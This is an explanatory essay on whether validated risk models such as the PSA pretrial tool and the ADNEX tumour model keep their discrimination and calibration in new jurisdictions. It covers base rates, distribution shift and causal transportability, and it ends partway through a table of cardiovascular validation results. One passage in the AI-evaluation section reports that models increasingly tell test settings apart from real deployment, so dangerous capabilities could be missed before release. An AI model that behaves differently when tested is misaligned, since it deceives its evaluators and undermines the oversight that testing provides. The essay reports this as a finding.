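# Whether validated risk models hold up in new jurisdictions, and what this means for AI evaluation

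## What it means to call a risk model validated

A risk model, or risk tool, is a rule that turns facts about a person into a score or a probability of a stated event within a stated time. Judges consult these scores when deciding whom to release before trial, and doctors consult them when choosing a treatment or deciding whom to test further. Many courts and hospitals do not build their own tools. Instead, a foundation, vendor or research group offers them one it describes as validated, which passed its tests on other people in another place, often years earlier. The court or hospital then has to decide how strongly those tests suggest that the tool will work for the people it will score.

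The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), an American court tool, shows how simple such a rule can be. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide for the courts that use it, lists nine factors, including age at arrest, pending charges, earlier convictions and missed court dates. The factors earn points towards three totals, for failing to appear in court, for a new arrest and for a new violent arrest. The first two totals become scores from 1 to 6, and the third becomes a yes-or-no flag. Each jurisdiction has to write its own matrix that matches scores to conditions of release.

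ADNEX is a clinical tool that estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between an advanced and a conservative operation, and doctors outside cancer centres can use it to decide on a referral. The "event" it predicts, malignancy, is already present when the doctor runs the model but has not yet been diagnosed. Its developers used data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, 2024) examine its results in 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour.

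### Internal and external validation

Internal validation estimates how well a model works in the population its development data came from. Developers need it because a model nearly always appears more accurate on the data used to build it. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, showed the size of this effect with records of 20,207 trauma patients. They repeatedly built a model of death within 28 days, using samples of different sizes, and tested each version on the same sample used to build it. They measured accuracy with the AUC, which shows how well a model ranks patients by risk, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. The AUC was 0.815 on the full dataset but ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 on small samples.

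One remedy is bootstrapping. The analyst draws many new samples from the original data, rebuilds the model in each, and records how much worse each rebuilt model does on the original data than on its own sample. Subtracting the average drop from the model's first result gives a more realistic figure. A cruder remedy is to hold some data back. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *What is Validation?*, a US government guide to justice tools, gives the example of a developer with records of 1,000 defendants who builds the model on a random 500 and tests it on the rest. It notes that criminal-justice developers commonly work this way. Collins and colleagues advise against it in most cases. It wastes data, and a developer who dislikes the result can split the file again. A court in another state has a plainer reason to object, because both halves come from the same courts, the same years and the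 same record-keeping.

External validation tests the unchanged model on people from another setting, which includes the population, the institution, how it takes measurements, and the period. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, stress that the analyst does not refit anything. The analyst uses the original model to make a prediction for each new person, then compares the predictions with what happened. When the new setting really differs, the purpose is to learn about transportability, the degree to which performance in one setting holds in another. An external validation in the place where the tool is used, or is intended to be used, is a local revalidation.

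Some errors are almost impossible to find through internal validation, which tests a model on the population it was developed in. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Calibration* that the average predicted risk matches the event rate as a matter of course at internal validation, so checking for that match is pointless. At external validation the two often differ.

### Discrimination and calibration

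Discrimination is how well a model ranks people who have the event above people who do not. The usual measure is the AUC, also called the C statistic. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in the 894 women.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues observe that if someone divided every ADNEX probability by 100, the AUC would still be 0.91, but even a woman at extreme risk of cancer would get a probability too low to support advanced surgery.

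Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. Of people given a risk of 20%, about 20% should have the event. The simplest check is whether the predictions are right on average. The analyst divides the observed number of events by the expected number, which is the sum of the predicted probabilities. An observed/expected (O/E) ratio of 1 is ideal. ADNEX had a ratio of 1.23, so 23% more cancers occurred than the model predicted.

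A model can have the right average and still spread its predictions badly. To check the spread, the analyst fits the line

logit(observed risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk)

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds. The calibration slope is b, and its ideal value is 1. Below 1, the predictions are too extreme: too high for people at high risk and too low for people at low risk. (With b held at 1, a is the calibration intercept, another measure of the average level, with an ideal value of 0.) The fullest check is a calibration curve, which plots observed against predicted risk over the whole range. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal.

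A model can do well on one of these checks and poorly on another. Riley and colleagues tested a model of death after a heart attack on 38,642 patients and found an almost perfect O/E ratio of 1.01 but a slope of 0.72. The calibration curve showed that predictions up to 15% were good and those above 20% were too high. Doctors would probably treat a patient with a 40% risk much as they treat one with a 30% risk, so the error might do little harm. Their model of breast cancer recurrence had an acceptable slope of 1.10 but an O/E ratio of 1.27.

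Elsewhere, poor calibration matters a great deal. Van Calster and colleagues cite a comparison of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk in two million British patients. NICE Framingham had an AUC of 0.776 and QRISK2 had 0.771, so they ranked patients about equally well. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk, and it put 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 above the usual treatment threshold of 20%, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

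The PSA gives scores, not probabilities, so it can't be calibrated until someone attaches a rate to each score. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) does this for New Mexico, where 10% of defendants with the lowest failure-to-appear score missed court, as did 51.5% of those with the highest. A judge in another state who used those percentages would assume that defendants there with the same scores miss court about as often.

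### One tool in two towns

An event's base rate is how often it happens in a population, and it can change sharply when a model moves to a new jurisdiction. Suppose a tool flags 70% of the people who will have the event (its sensitivity) and clears 70% of those who will not (its specificity). Two towns each use it to score 1,000 people. The base rate is 40% in Town A and 10% in Town B.

| Per 1,000 people | Town A | Town B |
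|---|---|---|
| Will have the event | 400 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged (70%) | 280 | 70 |
| Will not have the event | 600 | 900 |
| Of these, flagged (30%) | 180 | 270 |
| All flagged people | 460 | 340 |
| Flagged people who have the event | 280 / 460 = 61% | 70 / 340 = 21% |
| Unflagged people who have the event | 120 / 540 = 22% | 30 / 660 = 5% |

The share of flagged people who have the event is the positive predictive value. As a formula:

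positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

A flagged person in Town A is more likely than not to have the event, while a flagged person in Town B probably will not have it. Even an unflagged person in Town A is slightly more likely to have the event than a flagged person in Town B.

The AUC does not reflect any of this. If we randomly pair one person who had the event with one who did not, the tool ranks them correctly in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs. It gives both people the same result in another 42%, which count half. The AUC is therefore 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70 in both towns, since the calculation does not use the base rate.

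The difference between the towns does show up in calibration. Suppose the tool reports the risks from Town A, 61% for people it flags and 22% for people it doesn't. In Town B it would then predict about 354 events per 1,000 people, but only 100 would occur, giving an O/E ratio of 0.28. An analyst could correct the reported risks for Town B, but the tool would still flag the same people, and 79% of those flagged would still not have the event. Most real moves are also harder than this example, because differences in people, records and practice can change the two 70% figures as well.

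Something similar happened in New Mexico, where Severson and colleagues tested the PSA on 10,872 felony cases from two judicial districts. The AUC for missed court dates was nearly identical in the two districts, at 0.704 in the First and 0.700 in the Thirteenth, yet 35% of defendants missed court in the First and 21% in the Thirteenth. Violence was much less common, with a base rate of about 6% across both districts. Of the defendants with a violence flag, 12.7% went on to new violent activity before their case closed, compared with 4.7% of those without one. The flag does identify a group at higher risk, but a judge who took it as a forecast of violence would be wrong in about seven of every eight flagged cases.

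Accuracy, the share of correct classifications, is also a poor guide when events are rare. The hypothetical tool classifies 700 of 1,000 people correctly in either town, but a rule that flagged nobody would classify 900 correctly in Town B. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* points out that predicting no one will reoffend violently is wrong only 5% to 20% of the time, depending on the group, but is useless to a court that wants to find the people at highest risk.

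### Decision thresholds and net benefit

Whether 21% is high enough to act on depends on the action. The decision threshold is the probability at which acting becomes worthwhile, and it reflects how bad a missed case is compared with an unnecessary intervention. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, which means the doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

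Net benefit uses those odds to put both errors on one scale:

net benefit = sensitivity × base rate − (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) × w

Here w is the odds at the threshold t, or t / (1 − t). Net benefit is the number of true positives minus w times the number of false positives, divided by the number of people. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding seven true cases in every 100 people with no false positives. A tool is worth using if its net benefit is higher than that of acting on nobody, which is zero, and that of acting on everybody.

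Suppose both towns intervene when the predicted risk is at least 25%, accepting three needless interventions for each needed one, so that w is 1/3. In Town A the tool's net benefit is 0.28 − 0.18/3 = 0.22, slightly better than the 0.40 − 0.60/3 = 0.20 from intervening on everybody. In Town B the tool's net benefit is 0.07 − 0.27/3 = −0.02, which is worse than intervening on nobody.

ADNEX shows that a model can be useful even when its probabilities are too low. At a threshold of 10%, it marked 578 of the 894 women as high risk, 414 of whom had cancer. Its net benefit was 0.44, against 0.43 for giving everyone advanced surgery. The difference is small because almost half of the women had cancer and a 10% threshold gives heavy weight to missed cancers.

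No validation study can determine the threshold. In a hospital, either error usually harms the same patient, but in a court a false alarm harms the defendant and a miss may harm other people, so the choice of threshold is a matter of policy. This is one reason Van Calster and colleagues refuse to conclude from good discrimination and calibration that a model is fit for use, and hold that no AUC value shows that a model is useful.

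### A test done or a standard met

In practice, calling a risk model "validated" usually means only that someone has tested it. Collins and colleagues call the term ill defined and warn that readers wrongly take it as a sign of approval for clinical use. Many models that have been through a validation study perform poorly, and there is no agreed threshold below which a model fails.

People often use cut-offs to call a model validated, most commonly an AUC above 0.7 or 0.8. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) finds no scientific basis for them. In the New Mexico study, the researchers applied their cut-offs loosely. They adopted a published scale on which an AUC of 0.64 to 0.70 is fair and one above 0.71 is good. The failure-to-appear score had an AUC of 0.713 in the two districts together but only 0.704 and 0.700 in each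 alone, and the researchers described all three results as good. The violence flag scored 0.584, which is poor on the same scale. Data problems kept four of the six districts that used the tool out of the test, and information on race and ethnicity was missing for 64.6% of the cases.

Severson and colleagues nonetheless recommended that New Mexico keep using the PSA, improve the data, and tell judges more about how uncertain the violence predictions are. This is defensible, since two of the three outputs did reasonably well and a judge without the tool also has to guess. But a court elsewhere that heard only "validated in New Mexico" would not know about the weak flag or the missing districts.

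Van Calster and colleagues (2023) go further and argue that no model is ever validated once and for all, because populations and measurements differ between places and change over time. They regard a single external validation as a snapshot. One of their examples is a model of hospital deaths from COVID-19, which researchers tested in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. The average AUC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval, the range expected to contain the result in a new setting, ran from 0.63 to 0.87. The average O/E ratio was 0.65, with a prediction interval from 0.23 to 1.89. The next hospital to adopt the model might therefore see anywhere from about a quarter to nearly twice the number of deaths it predicted. A confidence interval around the average would not have shown this, because it describes how precisely the researchers know the average, not how far one hospital's result might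 be from it.

Evidence from elsewhere still has some value. Riley and colleagues hold that each time a model succeeds in a different population, it becomes more likely to succeed in an untested one. Van Calster and colleagues themselves grant that good, consistent results from tens of varied and recent settings would be reassuring, though no guarantee. An adopter therefore needs to know who was studied, where and when, which event was counted, how well the model did on discrimination and calibration, and how much the results varied between places.

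### The same question about AI systems

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI system under set conditions, from which people infer what the system can do or how it will behave in use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counts both benchmarks and red-teaming as evaluations. Benchmarks are fixed sets of scored tasks, and red-teaming is the search for inputs that make a system misbehave. Many proposals for regulating AI would use evaluation results to decide whether a developer may release a model.

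Someone evaluating an AI system faces the same question as a court with a borrowed risk tool, which is whether good results in one setting will carry over to others. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) treats this as a question about the link between the setting of the test and the setting of use. That link is hard to establish for a chatbot, because what users type next depends on their own choices, the interface and the model's earlier replies. The paper concludes that a benchmark average can't defensibly be read as a guarantee when nobody can justify the link. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly treats a single experiment with human users as evidence about one configuration of people, tasks and system.

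Government testers have been careful about the word "certification". In a statement reproduced in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), the UK's AI Safety Institute wrote that evaluations could not yet give confident assurance that a particular system is safe. The PSA and ADNEX also give the same result whether or not a researcher is checking, but AI models may not. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

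## Comparing the new setting with the old one

A court or hospital considering a tool developed elsewhere can learn a good deal before it has local outcome data. It can read in the developers' reports how they chose their subjects and defined the event, and ask its own staff how they record the same facts. An analyst can also run the tool on local records, without anyone acting on the scores, to see how many people fall at each level of risk. The analyst can't measure discrimination or calibration until it is known which of those people had the event. But comparing the settings still indicates which errors to expect and makes a later test much easier to interpret.

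### Three kinds of change

Let X be the predictors and Y the outcome, which is 1 for a person who has the event and 0 for a person who does not. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the share of the population with each combination of the two. It splits in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

P(X) is the case mix, the distribution of characteristics among the people scored. P(Y|X) is the true risk for people with given characteristics. P(Y) is the base rate. P(X|Y) is the distribution of characteristics among people who have the event and, separately, among people who do not.

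Machine-learning researchers name a shift after the part of the data distribution that changes, as *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) explains. In a covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. In a label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. In a concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so two people with identical records, one in each setting, have different risks.

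*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) explains why discrimination and calibration react differently to these shifts. The AUC compares people who had the event with people who did not, so it depends on P(X|Y). It stays the same under a label shift but normally changes under a covariate shift. Calibration depends on P(Y|X), so a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated under a covariate shift, as long as every kind of person in the new setting was also present in the old one. A label shift will make it miscalibrated.

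The guarantee for calibration holds only if the model is right for every combination of predictors. A model that overestimates risk for people over 80 may look well calibrated in a setting with few of them and badly calibrated in one with many.

A label shift multiplies everyone's odds of the event by the same number, the new base-rate odds divided by the old. Town A had a base rate of 40%, or odds of 2/3, and Town B had a base rate of 10%, or odds of 1/9, so the multiplier is 1/6. A flagged person in Town A had odds of 280 to 180, or 1.56. A flagged person in Town B has a sixth of those odds, 0.26, which is a 21% risk.

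According to Van Amsterdam, the shift an adopter should expect depends on the direction of causation between predictors and outcome. In prognosis, the predictors usually help to cause the outcome, as age and cholesterol help to cause a heart attack. Settings then differ mainly in their mix of patients, so the AUC should change but calibration should hold. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms that the model uses. Settings then differ in how common the disease is, so calibration should fail but the AUC should hold.

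To test this, van Amsterdam took 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models from a public registry and calculated how far each AUC had moved from its original value. The variance of these changes was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). That fits the theory, but only 16 of the validations concerned diagnostic models, and the registry had no calibration figures. Real models also mix causes and symptoms. Many diagnostic models, for example, include age, which is a cause of disease.

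The PSA is a prognostic tool, but its results in New Mexico do not follow the rule. Its AUC for missed court dates barely differed between two districts with very different base rates. This could be because something outside the nine factors, such as court reminders or public transport, changes everyone's odds by a similar amount, which would be a concept shift that looks like a label shift.

An adopter should also be careful when the AUC and calibration both stay the same in the new setting, because van Amsterdam argues that the settings were then probably too alike to test the model. If one changes and the other stays the same, that is stronger evidence of robustness.

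### Causes of changed performance

The table lists the practical causes, with the effects to expect and what an adopter can look at before outcomes exist.

| Cause | Kind of shift | Discrimination | Calibration | Early check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower or wider case mix | Covariate | Falls if narrower, rises if wider | Holds if the model is right for everyone | Spread of local scores |
| Different base rate that the predictors do not explain | Label, or concept | Holds, or nearly | Wrong on average | Local event rates from other records |
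| Different relation between predictors and outcome | Concept | Usually falls | Wrong average, wrong slope or both | Local services and unmeasured factors |
| Different recording of predictors | Covariate and concept | Usually falls | Wrong, in either direction | Forms, equipment and databases |
| Different definition of the outcome | Concept | Can move either way | Usually wrong on average | Definition and length of follow-up |
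| Different treatment or policing | Concept | Falls if treatment goes to high-risk people | Wrong on average, often worst at high risk | Local practice and enforcement |
| Passage of time | Any | Often steady | Tends to drift | Dates of the development data |

A narrower case mix lowers the AUC because people with similar risks are hard to rank. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) describe a study of ovarian tumour models at 17 centres in seven countries. The models had AUCs of 0.90 to 0.95 at cancer centres and 0.85 to 0.93 elsewhere. Narrower samples also explain about a third of the drop in AUC when 104 cardiovascular models were externally validated. A court's case mix could narrow without the court noticing, for instance if police released everyone accused of a minor offence with a citation and only the remaining defendants reached the judge.

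A different base rate does no harm when the predictors account for it. For example, a good model that includes age gives an older population higher risks. Differences that the predictors miss do cause problems. In *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) built a model of deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg, from 1,295 primary-care patients and tested it on three other groups. The first group had very similar predictors, but only 16% of its patients had a clot, compared with 22% of the development patients. The AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.76, and the predictions were too high. The calibration intercept was −0.52, so a patient given a 20% risk had an actual risk of about 13%.

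The relation between predictors and outcome can change because no dataset records everything that matters. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes such changes to missing variables and hidden confounders, and finds them common in tabular data. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) lists medical sources, including standards of care and the intensity of follow-up. A missing factor that changes everyone's odds equally barely affects how well a model ranks people by risk, but one that changes how much a predictor matters also makes the ranking worse. In the thrombosis data, a swollen calf multiplied the odds of a clot by about 3.2 among the development patients, 2.4 in two of the other groups and 4.1 in the third, though some of that variation is due to chance.

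How staff and machines record predictors can affect a model's performance more than who the patients are. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a deep-learning model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. The AUC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls. It fell to 0.52, close to guessing, when they also matched the patients on the scanner and the priority of the X-ray order. Much of the model's performance had come from how the hospital handled its patients, which might differ at another hospital.

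More careful measurement does not solve this and can even worsen performance, because the developers fitted the model's weights to less careful measurements. A jurisdiction adopting the PSA would want to know whether its local databases include court dates missed in other counties. If they don't, some defendants will get lower scores than the developers would have given them.

Definitions of the outcome vary just as much. Across 27 studies of delirium models, doctors assessed patients with about ten methods, from once to several times a day, and the recorded incidence varied widely. When seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia on 100 chest X-rays, all seven agreed on only 52. In courts, the length of follow-up is especially important. The New Mexico researchers counted new violence up to the end of each case, so a court with slower cases would give defendants more time to commit it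 and would record higher rates even if its defendants behaved identically.

Treatment is meant to change outcomes. If doctors treat the patients with the highest predicted risks, and the treatment works, events fall most where the predictions are highest. The model then appears to overestimate risk, and its AUC drops. Van Calster and colleagues point out that a model can itself cause this once doctors act on its predictions, and nobody observes what would have happened without treatment. Detention is the extreme case, since a detained defendant has no chance to miss court.

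Policing affects any tool that predicts arrests, because an arrest depends on the police as well as on the person. Suppose that 30% of released defendants commit a new offence in each of two cities. If police arrest half of these offenders in the first city and a fifth in the second, the base rates of new arrest are 15% and 6%. A tool from the first city would overpredict arrests in the second by a factor of 2.5, though it would rank people about as well. If police concentrate on certain neighbourhoods, how well the tool ranks people can change too, because two people who behave the same way have different chances of arrest.

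The passage of time affects a model through a mixture of the other causes. For example, EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated risk. In 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Patients had become older and were recorded as sicker, but surgery and anaesthesia had improved. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. Researchers found a similar pattern in models of kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals, which they built on 2003 data and followed to 2012. The AUCs stayed near 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated risk, whichever algorithm the researchers had used.

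### What local predictors can show

*Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review, recommends comparing case mix first and warns about differences in how sites collect data. Comparing two tables of averages rarely settles whether the settings are similar, because some characteristics will match and others won't. Debray and colleagues propose two ways to summarize the differences.

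An adopter can compare the new setting with the old one in two ways. The first uses the linear predictor, which is the log-odds that the risk model assigns to each person. Its mean indicates how many events the model predicts, and its standard deviation measures how varied the risks are. An adopter can calculate both from local records and compare them with the developers' figures, if the developers published them. The second uses a membership model, a regression that predicts which setting each person came from. If its AUC is close to 0.5, the two groups are hard to distinguish. Debray and colleagues include the outcome among the membership model's inputs, so an adopter without outcomes has to use the predictors alone. The membership model also requires individual records from the old setting, or a reconstruction of them.

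In the thrombosis study, these checks helped anticipate the change in discrimination but did not reveal a calibration problem. Risks in the second and third groups were more varied than in development, and the AUC rose as expected, from 0.79 to 0.82 and 0.85. The first group, which had the unexplained shortage of clots, was almost the same as the development patients, with a membership AUC of 0.56 and nearly identical linear predictors. The adopter would have expected similar performance and found predictions that were systematically too high.

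An overall comparison can also hide a minority of unfamiliar people. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) criticise the usual membership model, a simple regression, for missing complicated differences. They instead use an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild the development records. It rebuilds unfamiliar records badly, so the size of the error measures how unusual a new patient is. A developer can train it once and share it without sharing patient data.

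When the method was applied to deaths after heart-valve replacement in the Netherlands, acceptable overall results sometimes hid poor performance in a subgroup. In other cases, the model performed poorly overall but as well as in development for some groups of patients. An adopter who can't yet measure performance can at least find out how many local people fall outside the range of the development data.

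Some methods go further and estimate local performance from local predictors and old outcomes. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, reweight the model's errors in the old setting. Each old subject gets a weight proportional to

P(new setting | X) / P(old setting | X)

so people who resemble the local population count for more. The method depends on two conditions. Every kind of person in the new setting must also occur in the old one, and P(Y|X) must be the same in both. An analyst can look for violations of the overlap condition in the predictors. Nothing in the predictors can confirm that P(Y|X) is the same.

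Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, say this assumption cannot be tested without local outcomes, and suggest working out how wrong it would have to be to matter. For a yes-or-no outcome, their approach amounts to multiplying the odds of the event by a range of factors and recalculating performance each time. In the first thrombosis group the true factor was about 0.6, so an adopter who had tried factors from 0.5 to 2 would have been prepared for it.

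### Using causal diagrams to decide what carries over

If data can't show that P(Y|X) is the same in both settings, the argument that it is has to rest on knowledge of how the outcome comes about. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) developed a way to write that knowledge down. They focus mainly on the effects of treatments, but note that the method also helps carry over findings from observational studies.

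The analyst starts with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, and adds a square pointing to each variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. An analyst who leaves out a square is claiming that the variable's mechanism is the same in both. If every variable has a square, the old population offers no usable information about the new one.

In their example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older. If age is the only relevant difference, they can take the effect at each age in Los Angeles and average it over New York's ages:

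P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over ages z

The asterisk marks New York, and do(x) means someone assigned the treatment instead of observing who took it. Suppose the treatment prevents 2 deaths per 100 young patients and 10 per 100 old ones. It would prevent 4.4 deaths per 100 patients in a city where 30% of patients are old, and 6 per 100 where half are.

Now suppose the researchers recorded language skill instead of age, and skill differs between the cities. If New Yorkers are older, and skill only reflects age, the researchers need to adjust the Los Angeles effect. If New Yorkers are the same age but learn the language younger, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and adjusting for skill would introduce an error. The recorded data could be identical in both cases, so choosing the right calculation requires knowing why the populations differ. For this reason, Pearl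 and Bareinboim call transportability a causal notion and not a statistical one.

Their general condition for this kind of adjustment is that a set of measured variables blocks every path from the squares to the outcome. The adjustment then requires the effect at each level of those variables from the old setting, but only the frequency of each level from the new one. When a square points directly at the outcome, no measured variable can block that path, so outcome data must come from the new setting.

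The same reasoning applies to a risk tool, where the question is whether its predictors block every path. For missed court dates, a diagram might have arrows from past missed dates, court reminders and distance to the courthouse to the outcome. The PSA's nine factors do not block the path from reminders, so if two counties differ in their reminders, the failure rates from one won't apply in the other. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that the method requires enough background knowledge to say where the populations may differ. A court's own staff may have more of that knowledge than the tool's developers.

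### The model-based C statistic

A lower AUC in a new setting could mean the model is wrong there, or only that the people are more alike. The model-based C statistic separates the two. It is the AUC the model would have among the local people if all its predicted probabilities were correct.

*Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) describes how to simulate the AUC a model would have in the new setting if its predicted risks were correct. The analyst calculates each local person's predicted risk, simulates an outcome with that probability, calculates the AUC, and repeats the simulation at least 100 times. *A new concordance measure for risk prediction models in external validation settings* (van Klaveren, Gönen and colleagues, 2016) replaces the simulation with a formula. If p is the predicted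 risk, the formula weights every pair of people i and j by pᵢ(1 − pⱼ), the chance that i has the event and j does not. The statistic is the share of the total weight in pairs where pᵢ is higher than pⱼ, with ties counting half. The formula uses no observed outcomes, so an adopter can calculate the statistic at the start.

A hypothetical model sorts people into three levels of risk and is exactly right in the old setting. The new setting has fewer people at the highest and lowest levels.

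| Predicted risk | Old setting: people | Old setting: events | New setting: people | New setting: events if the model is right | New setting: events observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 40 | 200 | 20 | 40 |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 600 | 180 | 180 |
| 50% | 400 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 300 |
| AUC | | 0.73 | | 0.65 | 0.58 |

The model-based C statistic is 0.65, so the adopter can expect the AUC to fall from 0.73 to 0.65 even if nothing is wrong with the model. Once the outcomes are known, the AUC is 0.58. The further fall occurs because the model's predictors are more weakly related to the outcome here than in the old setting. Comparing the average predicted risk with the observed rate would have missed this, since the O/E ratio is exactly 1, but the calibration slope is only about 0.45.

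An unchanged AUC can be misleading too. In one of Nieboer and colleagues' simulations, the AUC was 0.92 in both settings, but the model-based C statistic was 0.96 in the new one because its population was more varied. Weaker predictor effects had cancelled out the benefit of the wider case mix. The researchers found the same pattern in real data on deaths after brain injury. Their model's AUC fell only from 0.71 in development to 0.69 in one of the later studies, but it should have reached 0.77 given the patients in that study.

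Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019), in *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, split a loss in AUC this way for another brain-injury model, which they built in 19 European centres and tested in 36 centres elsewhere. The expected AUC was 0.85 in the European centres and 0.83 for the case mix in the other centres. It was 0.78 after they adjusted the predictions to the outcomes in the other centres. Most of the loss therefore came from the model rather than from differences between the patients.

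### Whether a model can be validated once and for all

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no earlier test can guarantee how a model will perform in the next place, because performance varies between places and over time. Their examples of scanners, delirium and EuroSCORE make this variation hard to dispute.

An adopter can reply that no empirical claim is guaranteed, and that a hospital only needs a tool good enough for a stated use. For some tools, the variation between places may be too small to matter. *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* offers some support for this. The 4C Mortality Score had an average AUC of 0.80 across six groups of patients, with a 95% prediction interval of 0.72 to 0.86. The COVID-19 model that Van Calster and colleagues chose as their example had a much wider interval in the same review. A hospital that only wanted to rank its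 patients could have adopted the 4C score with some confidence, though six groups are few and these figures do not measure calibration.

The reply is strongest for uses that depend on ranking. A surgeon in 2011 could have used EuroSCORE to identify the patients at greatest risk, but would have been badly misled by its percentages when advising patients, since the average prediction was 2.7 times the observed mortality. For most tools, the evidence needed to support the reply does not exist. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* estimates from a review that only about 14% of clinical prediction models had undergone external validation by 2025.

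Van Calster and colleagues are right that a model should not be called "validated" without qualification, but their argument does not rule out a narrower claim that specifies the use, the kind of setting, the period and the error that users can tolerate. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that writers on external validity list threats but seldom state the conditions under which a result would carry over. An adopter who makes the narrower claim has to state those conditions. Each jurisdiction's matrix ties conditions of release to the PSA score, so an adopter of the PSA has to explain why defendants with the same score should miss court about as often in the new jurisdiction as in the old one.

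## How much accuracy cardiovascular models lose elsewhere

An adopter who has compared two settings still needs to know how much accuracy to expect a model to lose. Cardiology has the largest record, because researchers have built more than a thousand models of heart attack, stroke, heart failure and related events, and have tested a few of them dozens of times. Their results give a starting estimate of the loss when a tool is used in a new place, and show how far the loss in any one place can differ from that estimate.

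### The Tufts registry

The Tufts Predictive Analytics and Comparative Effectiveness Center keeps a public registry of cardiovascular models. For *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work*, the center's researchers took 1,382 models published between 1990 and 2015 and searched for every later paper that had tested one of them on new data. They found 2,030 external validations, concentrated on a few models. EuroSCORE, the heart-surgery model, had 94, while 807 models (58%) had none and about half of the rest had only one.

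The median AUC in these validations was 0.73, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.66 and 0.79. Compared with the AUCs that the developers had reported, the median change in discrimination was −11.1%. This percentage is easy to misread, because the researchers measured it from 0.5, the AUC of guessing, and not from zero:

change in discrimination = (new AUC − original AUC) / (original AUC − 0.5) × 100%

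A model with an AUC of 0.80 is 0.30 better than guessing. If it loses 11.1% of that 0.30, its AUC falls by 0.033, to about 0.77. Taking 11.1% off the whole 0.80 would wrongly give 0.71.

Individual results varied widely. In a quarter of the validations, the loss was at least 32.4%, enough to lower the same model's AUC from 0.80 to 0.70. But the AUC was at least as high as the original in 352 of the 1,147 validations (31%) for which the researchers had both figures.

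Some of this variation depended on how similar the two groups of patients were. For each of ten conditions, cardiologists wrote rules for comparing where patients were recruited, the entry criteria, the treatment, the treatment era and the length of follow-up. Two clinicians then graded each validation without knowing the model's original AUC or how common the event was in either group. A "closely related" validation used a later or geographically separate part of the developers' own dataset, a "related" one used a different dataset with no clinically important differences, and a "distantly related" one used a dataset with at least one such difference. The last two columns of the table show what the results would mean for a model with an original AUC of 0.80.

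| Similarity | Validations | Median change | Middle half of changes | Median new AUC | Middle half of new AUCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closely related | 123 | −3.7% | −13.2% to +3.1% | 0.79 | 0.76 to 0.81 |
| Related | 862 | −9.0% | −27.6% to +3.9% | 0.77 | 0.72 to 0.81 |
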